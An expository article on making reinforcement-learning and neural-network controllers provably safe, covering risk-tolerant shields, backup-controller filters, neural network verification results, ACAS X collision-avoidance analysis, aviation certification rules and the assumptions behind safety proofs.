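The elimination method rejects the corridor with gusts of up to +2 no matter how rarely they occur. Suppose a +2 gust comes in one step out of 1,000 and the air is otherwise still. A robot in cell 0 that keeps moving −1 will fall within the next five steps only if all five bring a +2 gust, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Most engineers would accept that risk.

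*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that can compute shields that tolerate some risk. For each action, the library calculates the probability that the robot will reach an unsafe state if it takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield forbids actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one.

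Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a simulated robot that crosses ground beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping on some tiles. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the robot learned quickly and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable score but kept falling in throughout training. In another test, an opponent patrolled the area. They built the shield for an opponent that makes the worst possible moves and set the threshold to zero. The shielded robot soon learned to reach its goal, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

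A 1% risk threshold applies to each action separately and assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterward, so more than 1% of runs can fail. A robot that takes an independent 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Engineers must also know how often the robot slips, while a worst-case shield requires only a limit on how far it can slip.

TempestPy is mainly meant to make shields easier to use. Pranger and Könighofer write that shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning because setting them up requires expertise in formal methods. With their library, developers can add a shield to standard training code in a few lines, but they usually still have to write the environment model themselves. The library also stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

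### Backup controllers

Computing the safe set in advance on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six variables. For a drone with ten or more, engineers can instead check during flight that a backup controller could still bring the drone to safety. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe plans work on the same principle.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build such a filter in three steps:

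1. They prove that a simple controller can hold the machine inside a small region around a steady state.
2. They train a backup controller to reach that region quickly without breaking the safety rule on the way.
3. At every decision, a program calculates where the backup controller would take the machine from its current state. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps a safe return possible.

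The backup controller can be an unverified neural network, because the program checks the path the machine would take under its control. A poor backup therefore makes the machine more cautious but does not reduce its safety.

They tested the method on a simulated drone with ten variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 meters, which was above the 3-meter ceiling. They trained each kind of controller ten times and flew every resulting controller 1,000 times.

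| Training method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 meters |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 meters |
| Filter with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 meters |
| Filter with a learned backup | 100% | 0.59 meters |

The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the filter had to intervene less. The calculations took 0.62 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for a real drone. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no flight stayed below the ceiling, because the controller had learned to fly only with the filter in place.

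The proof assumes that the drone follows known equations exactly, with no randomness, so it does not cover wind. All the flights were simulated. A gust could push the drone into a state from which the backup no longer works. To rule that out, the program would have to check every path the drone might take under the backup, given the allowed gusts. This reachable-set calculation takes more computing.

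### A backup controller in fighter jets

Fighter jets already use a backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to protect human pilots rather than learning software. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over and pulls it up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the system as a joint project of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA.

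Like a shield, the system leaves the pilot alone most of the time. According to Air Combat Command, one of its design rules is to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. It also works when the pilot cannot act. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how the system recovered an F-16 after its trainee pilot lost consciousness from g-forces.

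Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these accidents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Both the laboratory and the manufacturer have an interest in the system's success, but the rescues are actual events. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS…*, and Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

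The evidence for Auto GCAS in these accounts comes from flight tests and rescues, not a mathematical proof. They show that a simple backup can protect an aircraft from a pilot whose behavior nobody could model. But the ground doesn't move, and a climb nearly always leads away from it, whereas there is rarely such a reliable way to escape other aircraft. Weber describes a companion system for avoiding midair collisions and a combined version of the two. Combining them is harder than running them side by side, because a climb that avoids the ground could lead into another aircraft.

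The pilot can also override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. That makes sense because a trained pilot may have information the system lacks. A learning controller with the same option could bypass the filter meant to limit its actions.

### Whether a filter rules out good controllers

Developers often worry that a filter will make a robot safe but mediocre. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The main idea is short:

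- A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so the best safe controller would behave in the same way behind the filter and earn the same score.
- The filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action. Whatever controller the robot learns, its actual behavior is therefore safe, and it cannot score higher than the best safe controller.
- The highest score behind the filter is therefore the same as the highest score that any safe controller could earn. An algorithm that finds the one also finds the other.

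The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the safe set and that the environment, the scoring and the filter don't change over time. Developers must also keep the same filter when they deploy the robot. The comparison covers only controllers with no chance of failure, so one that accepts a tiny risk might score higher.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and driving fast around a circle inside four walls. Finding a perfect filter was impractical, so they tried two approximations. One simulated a backup maneuver before each action and checked that the car could still stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other used a neural network to estimate which states are safe, and it allowed some violations, but fewer than with no filter. With either filter, the car's final scores matched or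 exceeded those of cars trained without one.

Other experiments suggest that the filter should be present from the start of training, because a controller trained without it learns a plan that the filter then keeps interrupting. Brorholt and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The car's penalty for falling short of the task was 39% lower when they used the filter during training than when they added it only afterward. Yun and colleagues' drone stayed safe with a filter added after training, but it tracked the loop 41% to 45% less accurately.

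A perfect filter is the condition engineers are least likely to meet, and the corridor example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the robot earns a point for every step it spends in cell 4, and the corridor turns out to have no wind. An unshielded robot could walk to cell 4 and stay there. The shield that is perfect for gusts of up to +1 is far too strict here. It forbids the move from cell 3 to cell 4, so a robot that starts farther back never reaches cell 4 and earns nothing.

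### Learning the wind during flight

One remedy is to measure the disturbances and adjust their limits while the robot trains. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, using a small real drone in a model canyon. As the canyon narrowed, air from the rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed the drone more.

A program predicted the average disturbance and its spread over the next few steps from recent measurements, and set the limits at three standard deviations either side of the average. Before each action, the filter calculated the reachable set for disturbances within those limits. It allowed the action only if the set stayed clear of the walls and the drone could return to its current state from any state in the set. Otherwise, a conventional controller took over for that step.

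On average over five flights each, 25% of the learning controller's actions in the canyon passed the check with fixed worst-case limits, compared with 63% with the learned limits. The controller could therefore practice much more in the narrow part, where it most needed to.

The resulting guarantee is weaker because some disturbances will exceed three standard deviations, as with the limits for Rober and colleagues' boat. If the disturbances follow a bell curve exactly, this would happen about every seven seconds, because the drone's controller ran at 50 steps per second. One such disturbance need not cause a crash, but the reachable set no longer covers everything that can happen. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also note that the method doesn't handle sudden events such as a person pushing the drone. Their conventional controller was designed for still air, so they didn't prove that it could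 take over safely.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues measured how often the learning controller could act, but not whether it flew better as a result. They trained it to match the conventional controller's actions, so it had little chance of learning to fly better than that controller.

### Whether training in simulation makes shields unnecessary

The canyon drone is the only robot in these learning experiments that trained in the real world. The others trained in simulation, which Curcio and colleagues point out confines the hazards of training to a virtual environment. This is a good reply to the claim that guarantees must come before training, because a controller that learns by trial and error can do harm before testing is complete only if it learns on a real machine.

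A shield needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. Engineers who already have such a model could use it to build a simulator and train the robot there.

However, a shield usually needs a much simpler model than a simulator does. The water tank's shield, for example, needs only the limits on the flow of water. To learn energy-efficient heating in simulation, the controller would also need an accurate model of how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, and nobody has one. With the shield, it can learn this safely on the real tank. Shields are therefore most useful for training when safety depends on simple physics and good performance depends on details that can be learned only on the real machine, such as the heater's energy use or the air currents in the canyon.

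A robot that trains entirely in simulation doesn't need a guarantee before training to keep people safe. It needs one when it leaves the simulator, and again if it keeps learning in service. Training with the filter in simulation is still useful because the controller then performs better when deployed with it. Developers who want to deploy the controller without a filter have to show that the trained network is safe by itself.

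## Checking a trained neural controller before deployment

After training, a neural-network controller is usually a fixed function. It takes a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, and returns a command. A proof that it is safe without a filter has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs it could receive.

The network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

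### Bounding the output for a whole region of inputs

Consider a network with two neurons and one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 2:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose y is a steering command and any value of 1.5 or more is dangerous. Testing x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives outputs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. All five outputs are below 1.5, but these tests don't cover the values of x in between.

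Interval arithmetic covers those values by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron receives a number between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This range is guaranteed to contain every possible y, but it is too wide to rule out a dangerous command. An output of 2 is impossible because x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and no more than 1 in the second. Splitting the input range into pieces narrows the output range only slowly, and with four pieces the upper limit is still 1.5.

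A program can find the exact range by considering separately the cases in which each neuron is on or off:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the command is safe. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, splits a neuron into its two cases only after several attempts to avoid doing so. In their tests, it always split far fewer than 300 neurons.

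Many newer programs first enclose each neuron's output between straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, the second neuron's output is never below x − 1 and never above x/2. Since the first neuron's output is x, y must lie between x − x/2, which is x/2, and x − (x − 1), which is 1. So y stays between 0 and 1, and the program finds this range without splitting. The lines are rarely this accurate in larger networks, so programs split cases where the result is too loose.

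### From one command to a whole journey

A steering command between 0 and 1 may still take the car off the road, depending on the car's position, its motion and the network's next commands. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, for example, proved that one aircraft network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but they did not prove that the turn prevents a collision.

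To check whether a trained neural controller is safe, a program has to analyze the network and the vehicle together. It bounds the network's commands for all the states the vehicle could be in, calculates the reachable set one step later, and repeats the process from that set. Any overestimate in one step carries over to the next.

Suppose a robot is within 0.1 meters of the middle of its path, and at every step its network commands a sideways move that removes half of the error. After ten steps, the robot is within about 0.1 millimeters of the middle. But a program that treats the position and the correction as two unrelated ranges must allow for a correction in the wrong direction. The range of possible positions it computes grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it can't rule out an error of 5.8 meters. The cause is the same as in the two-neuron network, where interval arithmetic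 ignored the fact that both neurons receive the same x.

Better programs store formulas for how the command depends on the position. They also divide the starting region into smaller parts and analyze each one, which takes more computing time.

### The 2026 verification competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, shows what programs for checking neural controllers can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four programs that attempted 12 problems. No network had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers (those between input and output) or 12 inputs.

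| Problem | Variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance after the car ahead slows | 6 | 5 seconds | All four programs proved it safe, in about 3 seconds or less |
| Four-rotor drone reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 seconds | Two programs proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot driving around an obstacle to a goal | 4 | 6 seconds | Two programs proved it for an ordinary network, and all four for a specially trained one |
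| Airplane staying level and on course | 12 | 2 seconds | Three programs found a violation |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 seconds | One program proved it, for a smaller starting region |
| Spacecraft keeping to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 seconds | No program proved it for the full starting region |

The spacecraft problem was hard even though it has a third as many variables as the drone, so the number of variables doesn't explain the difficulty. The spacecraft seemed to behave well in simulation, but its calculated reachable set kept growing until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance. They suggest that the pole is difficult because the network makes 50 decisions a second, and each can add to the error.

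Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. One of the robot's networks learned from whole regions of inputs at a time instead of single points. CORA, one of the verification programs, took about two seconds to verify that network and nearly seven minutes to verify the ordinary one.

The model must also match the way the software runs. Three programs proved that a network can control a pendulum as required if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth program can only model a network that updates continuously, and the same network failed under that assumption.

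The programs solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one became much faster. They are far from handling the largest controllers now in use. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks, whereas the most capable robots increasingly use diffusion models and transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots.

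### Proofs without a time limit

None of the competition's proofs covers more than 40 seconds. A barrier function can prove safety for a trip of any length, if engineers can find one for a system with a neural network.

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, let simulations suggest the function and then proved that it works. Their example was a car with a neural network that steers it along a path. The state consists of the car's distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The method has four steps:

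1. Simulate the car from random starting states.
2. Find a simple function W of the state that falls along all the simulated journeys.
3. Have an automated solver search the whole region between the starting states and the unsafe ones for any state where W doesn't fall. If it finds one, simulate the car from there and return to step 2.
4. Choose a level of W whose boundary encloses all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and have the solver check both conditions.

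The boundary is an ellipse. W falls everywhere on it, so the car can never cross it from the inside. The solver checks W independently of the simulations, so a misleading simulation can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

Finding W usually took one to three rounds. The whole process took an average of 55 seconds for a network with 10 neurons, 746 seconds for one with 300 and 153 seconds for one with 1,000, so the time depended on more than size. But the problem was very simple, with a car moving at constant speed along a straight path and no disturbances. Tuncali and colleagues also assumed that the deployed network would calculate exactly as the solver's version did.

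*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses an existing safety proof instead of searching for a new function. The proof, such as the passive-safety proof for ground robots, shows that a vehicle is safe as long as its controller obeys certain limits. A program then checks that the network obeys those limits in every state the proof covers. The program only has to bound one command at a time, so errors don't build up over many steps, and the result holds for a trip of any length.

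One study checked a 256-neuron cruise-control network against limits that allow the car to coast or accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterward. About 3% of the network's inputs led to commands that broke these limits, and some of those commands caused crashes in simulation. A program listed all the regions where the network broke the limits, and the network was retrained with extra practice in those regions. After two rounds of retraining, it could be proved safe everywhere except at very small gaps, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

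The proof that the car would stay safe indefinitely took about two minutes. For comparison, four programs that calculate reachable sets were run on 0.009% of the same states. One proved that the car would be safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three proved nothing. But the indefinite proof assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so it is much less useful on a real road than it sounds.

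In one example, a trained neural network flew an airship that had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, and the researchers expected verification to show that it was safe or nearly so. Instead, its commands were potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space. The gusts in training and testing were completely random, so dangerous sequences almost never occurred.

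If a controller completes 30,000 steps without a crash, the zero-failure rule implies only that its crash rate is below about one in 10,000 steps. Unlike the simulated gusts, real wind can push in the same direction for several seconds, so the dangerous sequences may be fairly common outdoors.

### How engineers tested ACAS X

Researchers have both tested and formally analyzed aircraft collision avoidance systems. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its successor, ACAS X, is also an accepted international standard. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two systems differ.

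TCAS follows rules written by experts, whereas the main version of ACAS X uses a large table. It looks up the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The table lists an expected penalty for each possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest penalty.

Engineers calculate the table backward in time from a possible collision, much as in Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, but they average over the other aircraft's likely movements instead of assuming the worst. The calculation penalizes collisions very heavily and alerts only slightly, so the table may give no alert when a collision is possible but unlikely. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, for example, it can be better to wait until it's clear which will be higher. Withholding alerts in such cases reduces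 false alarms, but it also means a worst-case analysis can be expected to find faults.

To test how well the system works in realistic traffic, researchers used nine months of radar recordings from across much of the United States to build statistical models of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They could then simulate as many encounters as they needed. *Reluplex* cites earlier certification work that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had ended in a near collision, that would have bounded the risk at about two in a million per encounter. The bound per flight would be even lower, because most flights never involve such an encounter.

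Simulation can also show how much a system helps. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

Lee and colleagues stress-tested ACAS X prototypes in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator also modeled the sensors and pilots, so the search could find failures caused by a bad measurement or a slow response.

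### What formal analysis found

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues identified states from which each piece of advice is safe, proving that a pilot who follows it with at least a specified acceleration will avoid a near mid-air collision. They compared these states with the ACAS X table, and Teuber and colleagues report that the comparison showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. A later analysis, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), treats the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

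The table's version for drones, ACAS Xu, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons and scored five possible pieces of advice, from no turn to a strong left or right turn. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked the networks with Reluplex.

The researchers used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. One property, that a network never reports the situation as clear when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain conditions, held for all 42 networks checked. Another concerned the score for "clear" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later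 judged that behavior acceptable, so the property was too strict.

Reluplex found one real fault, which simulations had already revealed. After advising a weak left turn, a network could disagree with the table even when the aircraft were far apart vertically. The proofs gave more certainty than simulation, which could only test samples, but Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and its developers did not guarantee that rounding could never affect a result.

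In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analyzed networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits, but they found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those limits. They could restore the guarantee by, for example, reducing the penalty for issuing an alert, but the system would then probably interrupt pilots more often.

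Teuber and colleagues checked a set of neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has 270 neurons, and the system chooses which one to use based on its previous advice. The check covered every situation in which the other aircraft flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, the aircraft are between 6 and 40 seconds from a possible near collision, and following the right advice could still prevent it.

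Two of the eight networks were safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six were unsafe, and the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 faulty regions for each. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that speed, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a partial search found faults even in the two networks that had passed.

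This doesn't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, which concerned particular networks and limits on movement. The thousands of faulty regions also don't mean that collisions would be common, because the regions may be tiny and the analysis doesn't show whether the system's own earlier advice would ever bring an aircraft into one. The analysis also excludes the "clear of conflict" message, so even the two safe networks could fail to warn the pilot when they should.

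The 2026 competition included a smaller system of the same kind, and its results depended heavily on the chosen property and starting states. One aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends toward it, and must stay more than 100 feet above it for ten seconds. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the system passed if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations but failed if the pilot chose the least helpful one.

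At a descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, the controller failed either way, but no controller could have passed. Even with the strongest response the problem allows, a pull-up at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft would drop another 37 feet, and it has at most 33 feet to spare. The two aircraft are also more than 20 seconds apart horizontally at that point, so this failure would not count as a near mid-air collision under the usual definition.

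### Where tests and proofs differed

The published work on ACAS X is only limited evidence that proofs catch faults that tests miss. The fault Reluplex found was already known from simulation. Teuber and colleagues compared their long list of faults with earlier formal analyses, not with simulated encounters, so it isn't clear how many of those faults testing would have found. The airship is a much clearer example, although its 30,000 test steps were far less testing than 1.5 million simulated encounters.

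Formal analysis adds a list of faulty regions that is complete within its model. Developers can use the list to retrain the controller, as with the cruise-control network, or they can hand those situations to a backup controller.

The tests covered dangers that these proofs left out. Pilots don't always follow advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. A proof that assumes pilots follow advice doesn't cover such a case, but a simulator can include pilots who respond late or not at all. Lee and colleagues also tested encounters between three aircraft, while the proofs about the neural versions concern two.

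The proofs assume that the other aircraft's position is known. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list this among the main assumptions that fail in real autonomous systems. ACAS X itself works with a range of possible positions because its measurements, especially of direction, can be poor.

A proof that a collision-avoidance system's advice never causes a collision would hold even if the system alerted pilots far too often. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS, one such system, issues many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, which can distract pilots and lead them to distrust its advice. Only tests on simulated or recorded traffic can show how often pilots would hear an alert.

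### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation already has rules for using proofs in place of some tests. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to show that their code meets every requirement and that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them meet some of these objectives by formal analysis. For example, if they prove that a piece of code gives the right result for every permitted input, they may not need to test it with selected inputs.

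DO-333 requires developers who use formal proofs to write the requirement in precise mathematical notation, justify every assumption, and show that their method never reports a property as true when it might be false. When a proof replaces tests, they must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the actual aircraft computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the hardware runs it correctly.

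A neural network fits poorly into this system. The same few lines of code calculate every neuron, so a handful of tests can exercise all the code while revealing almost nothing about the network's behavior. That behavior depends on thousands of weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. Proving properties of the whole network, as Reluplex does, is a possible substitute, but a verification program that can't rule out rounding errors would have trouble meeting the condition about false results.

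The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers who follow it should define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check how the trained model performs on new data. They should also show, for example with formal methods, that small changes in the input don't cause unreasonable changes in the output. The guidance was not binding and did not cover systems that continue to learn in service.

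In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished systems that have finished learning from systems that keep learning while they operate. It favors building experience gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. A network that tells pilots how to avoid a collision would not be a lower-risk use. The versions of ACAS X that Katz and colleagues describe as accepted standards still use tables.

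## The assumptions behind a proof and how they are checked

Critics of formal verification object that a proof covers only a model, while accidents happen in the real world. People who write such proofs accept this. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) state in *ModelPlex* that any model deviates from the real world. The two sides disagree about how much a proof is worth given that deviation, and the answer depends on whether engineers can check that the machine and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

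### From the model to the real machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe the connection as a rule of inference. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model, and an operational guarantee is a property of a real machine in its real surroundings. An assumption links the two, and it must be something that observations could show to be false. The rule is:

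abstract guarantee + assumptions that hold ⇒ operational guarantee

For the braking vehicle, the abstract guarantee is that the modeled vehicle stops within 10 meters from a speed of 10 meters per second. The assumptions are that full braking always slows the real vehicle by at least 5 meters per second squared, and that the vehicle starts to brake at least 10 meters from the obstacle. If both hold on a particular street, the real vehicle stops in time there. If either fails, the guarantee doesn't apply, though the vehicle may still stop in time because the wind may be lighter than the proof allows for.

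Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on controlling, verifying and monitoring cyber-physical systems. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and safety was the most common kind of guarantee. They left out statements that no observation could contradict, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". One assumption can concern several things, so they gave the 423 assumptions 637 labels. The examples in the table are for a braking vehicle.

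| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 53.8% | The equations describe the vehicle's motion accurately at all permitted speeds |
| Surroundings, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% | Obstacles stay below a stated top speed |
| Physical limits, timing and starting states | 18.7% | The brakes deliver at least a stated force |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Measured distances are off by at most 0.1 meters |

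The last figure is surprisingly low, since a vehicle can avoid only what it detects. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance claims. Li and colleagues infer that many papers take accurate sensing for granted. They also found that papers about systems with neural networks rarely stated what properties the network needed.

They cite one paper, by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, as an example of how to do better. Its safety guarantee assumes that the sensor misses at most k readings in any m consecutive time steps, which an engineer can check against a log.

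The survey may exaggerate the problem because it covers published research rather than engineering practice, and conference papers have page limits. A broad label such as "system abstraction" can also hide an assumption about sensors. But anyone applying one of these theorems to a real robot still has to work out the unstated conditions.

### How a guarantee stops applying

The model may have the physics wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. Some of the 20 requirements that engineers had written for it seemed to be satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed ran into the limits of the hardware. The braking model could fail in a similar way, because it assumes that the brakes work instantly. If they take 0.3 seconds to engage, the vehicle travels 3 meters before it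 starts to slow, and a 10-meter gap is too short even without wind.

A disturbance may exceed the limit assumed in a proof. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that flies along a wall and estimates its position partly from camera images of the ground. This works in light wind, but stronger wind tilts the drone, the camera loses track of ground features, and the position errors grow. The drone also follows its commands less accurately. A single gust can therefore break the assumptions about wind, sensors and motors together, so engineers can't treat these as separate risks.

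The software may fail to detect an obstacle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows a simulated road in bad weather where a standard object detector misses a vehicle completely. A robot that follows the passive-safety rule leaves enough room only around the obstacles it detects, so it could drive into this vehicle.

Finally, the safety property may leave out something people care about. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Suppose engineers have proved that the robot never touches anyone while moving. Even if every assumption holds and the guarantee is true of the real robot, the person can still slip on the wet floor. Checking the assumptions can't reveal this omission. Somebody has to think of the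 hazard, as with the bus passengers in Tallinn.

### Why perception is the hardest part

Engineers can express a limit on wind or braking as a number, but they can't define mathematically what every pedestrian looks like to a camera. A color image with a million pixels is a list of three million numbers, and no known formula separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't, so engineers train neural networks to do it. Alur and colleagues write that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which depend on what an image shows, because they typically have no analytical form.

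Researchers can prove that a neural network gives the same answer when every pixel in an image changes by a small amount. Alur and colleagues consider such changes artificial, since in practice images change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene. Fog can change nearly every pixel by more than the proof covers, even though a pedestrian is still in the scene.

Farrell and colleagues give examples that are even harder to capture. The training data may contain too few people carrying umbrellas, and new kinds of road furniture appear over time. A car may correctly recognize a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus, then wrongly conclude that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

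Some mistakes also matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph speed limit sign may drive into crossing traffic. Both mistakes lower a network's overall accuracy by the same amount, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety.

### Perception contracts

One way around the problem is to describe the errors that perception software makes instead of the images it receives. A perception contract lists, for each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, every output that the software might produce. Miao and colleagues give two conditions for a valid contract:

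- Conformance: the software's real output is always on the list, in all the conditions that the contract covers.
- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle inside its safe set whichever output on the list it receives.

Provers can check correctness by treating the perception error as another disturbance with a limit. Engineers still have to test whether the real camera and network keep the error within that limit, by comparing recorded outputs with the ground truth.

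Suppose the contract states that the measured distance to the vehicle ahead is within 3 meters of the true distance. If the software reports 20 meters, the true distance is between 17 and 23 meters, and the controller should brake as if it were 17.

Miao and colleagues use this idea to correct perception errors while the car drives. They collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and software outputs from three hours of simulated driving, and used them to train a neural network to estimate which true states could have produced a given output. A program then picks the riskiest of those states, and the controller acts as if it were the real one.

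The proof that the car stays safe assumes that the estimated set always contains the true state and that the controller would be safe with perfect perception. It also assumes that states can be ranked by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for distance, since braking that is hard enough for a 17-meter gap is also hard enough for a 23-meter one. It is less plausible for steering, because the right correction for a car to the left of its lane is wrong for a car to the right.

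Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather (one clear and five bad) and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception. With the real perception software, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish them than with perfect perception.

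The logs of the other 12 scenarios showed that the true state had fallen outside the estimated set. Nine of the 12 involved the same controller, while another controller was safe in every scenario with the correction on. The danger of a perception error therefore depends on the controller that receives it, so a camera system that is good enough for one car may not be for another.

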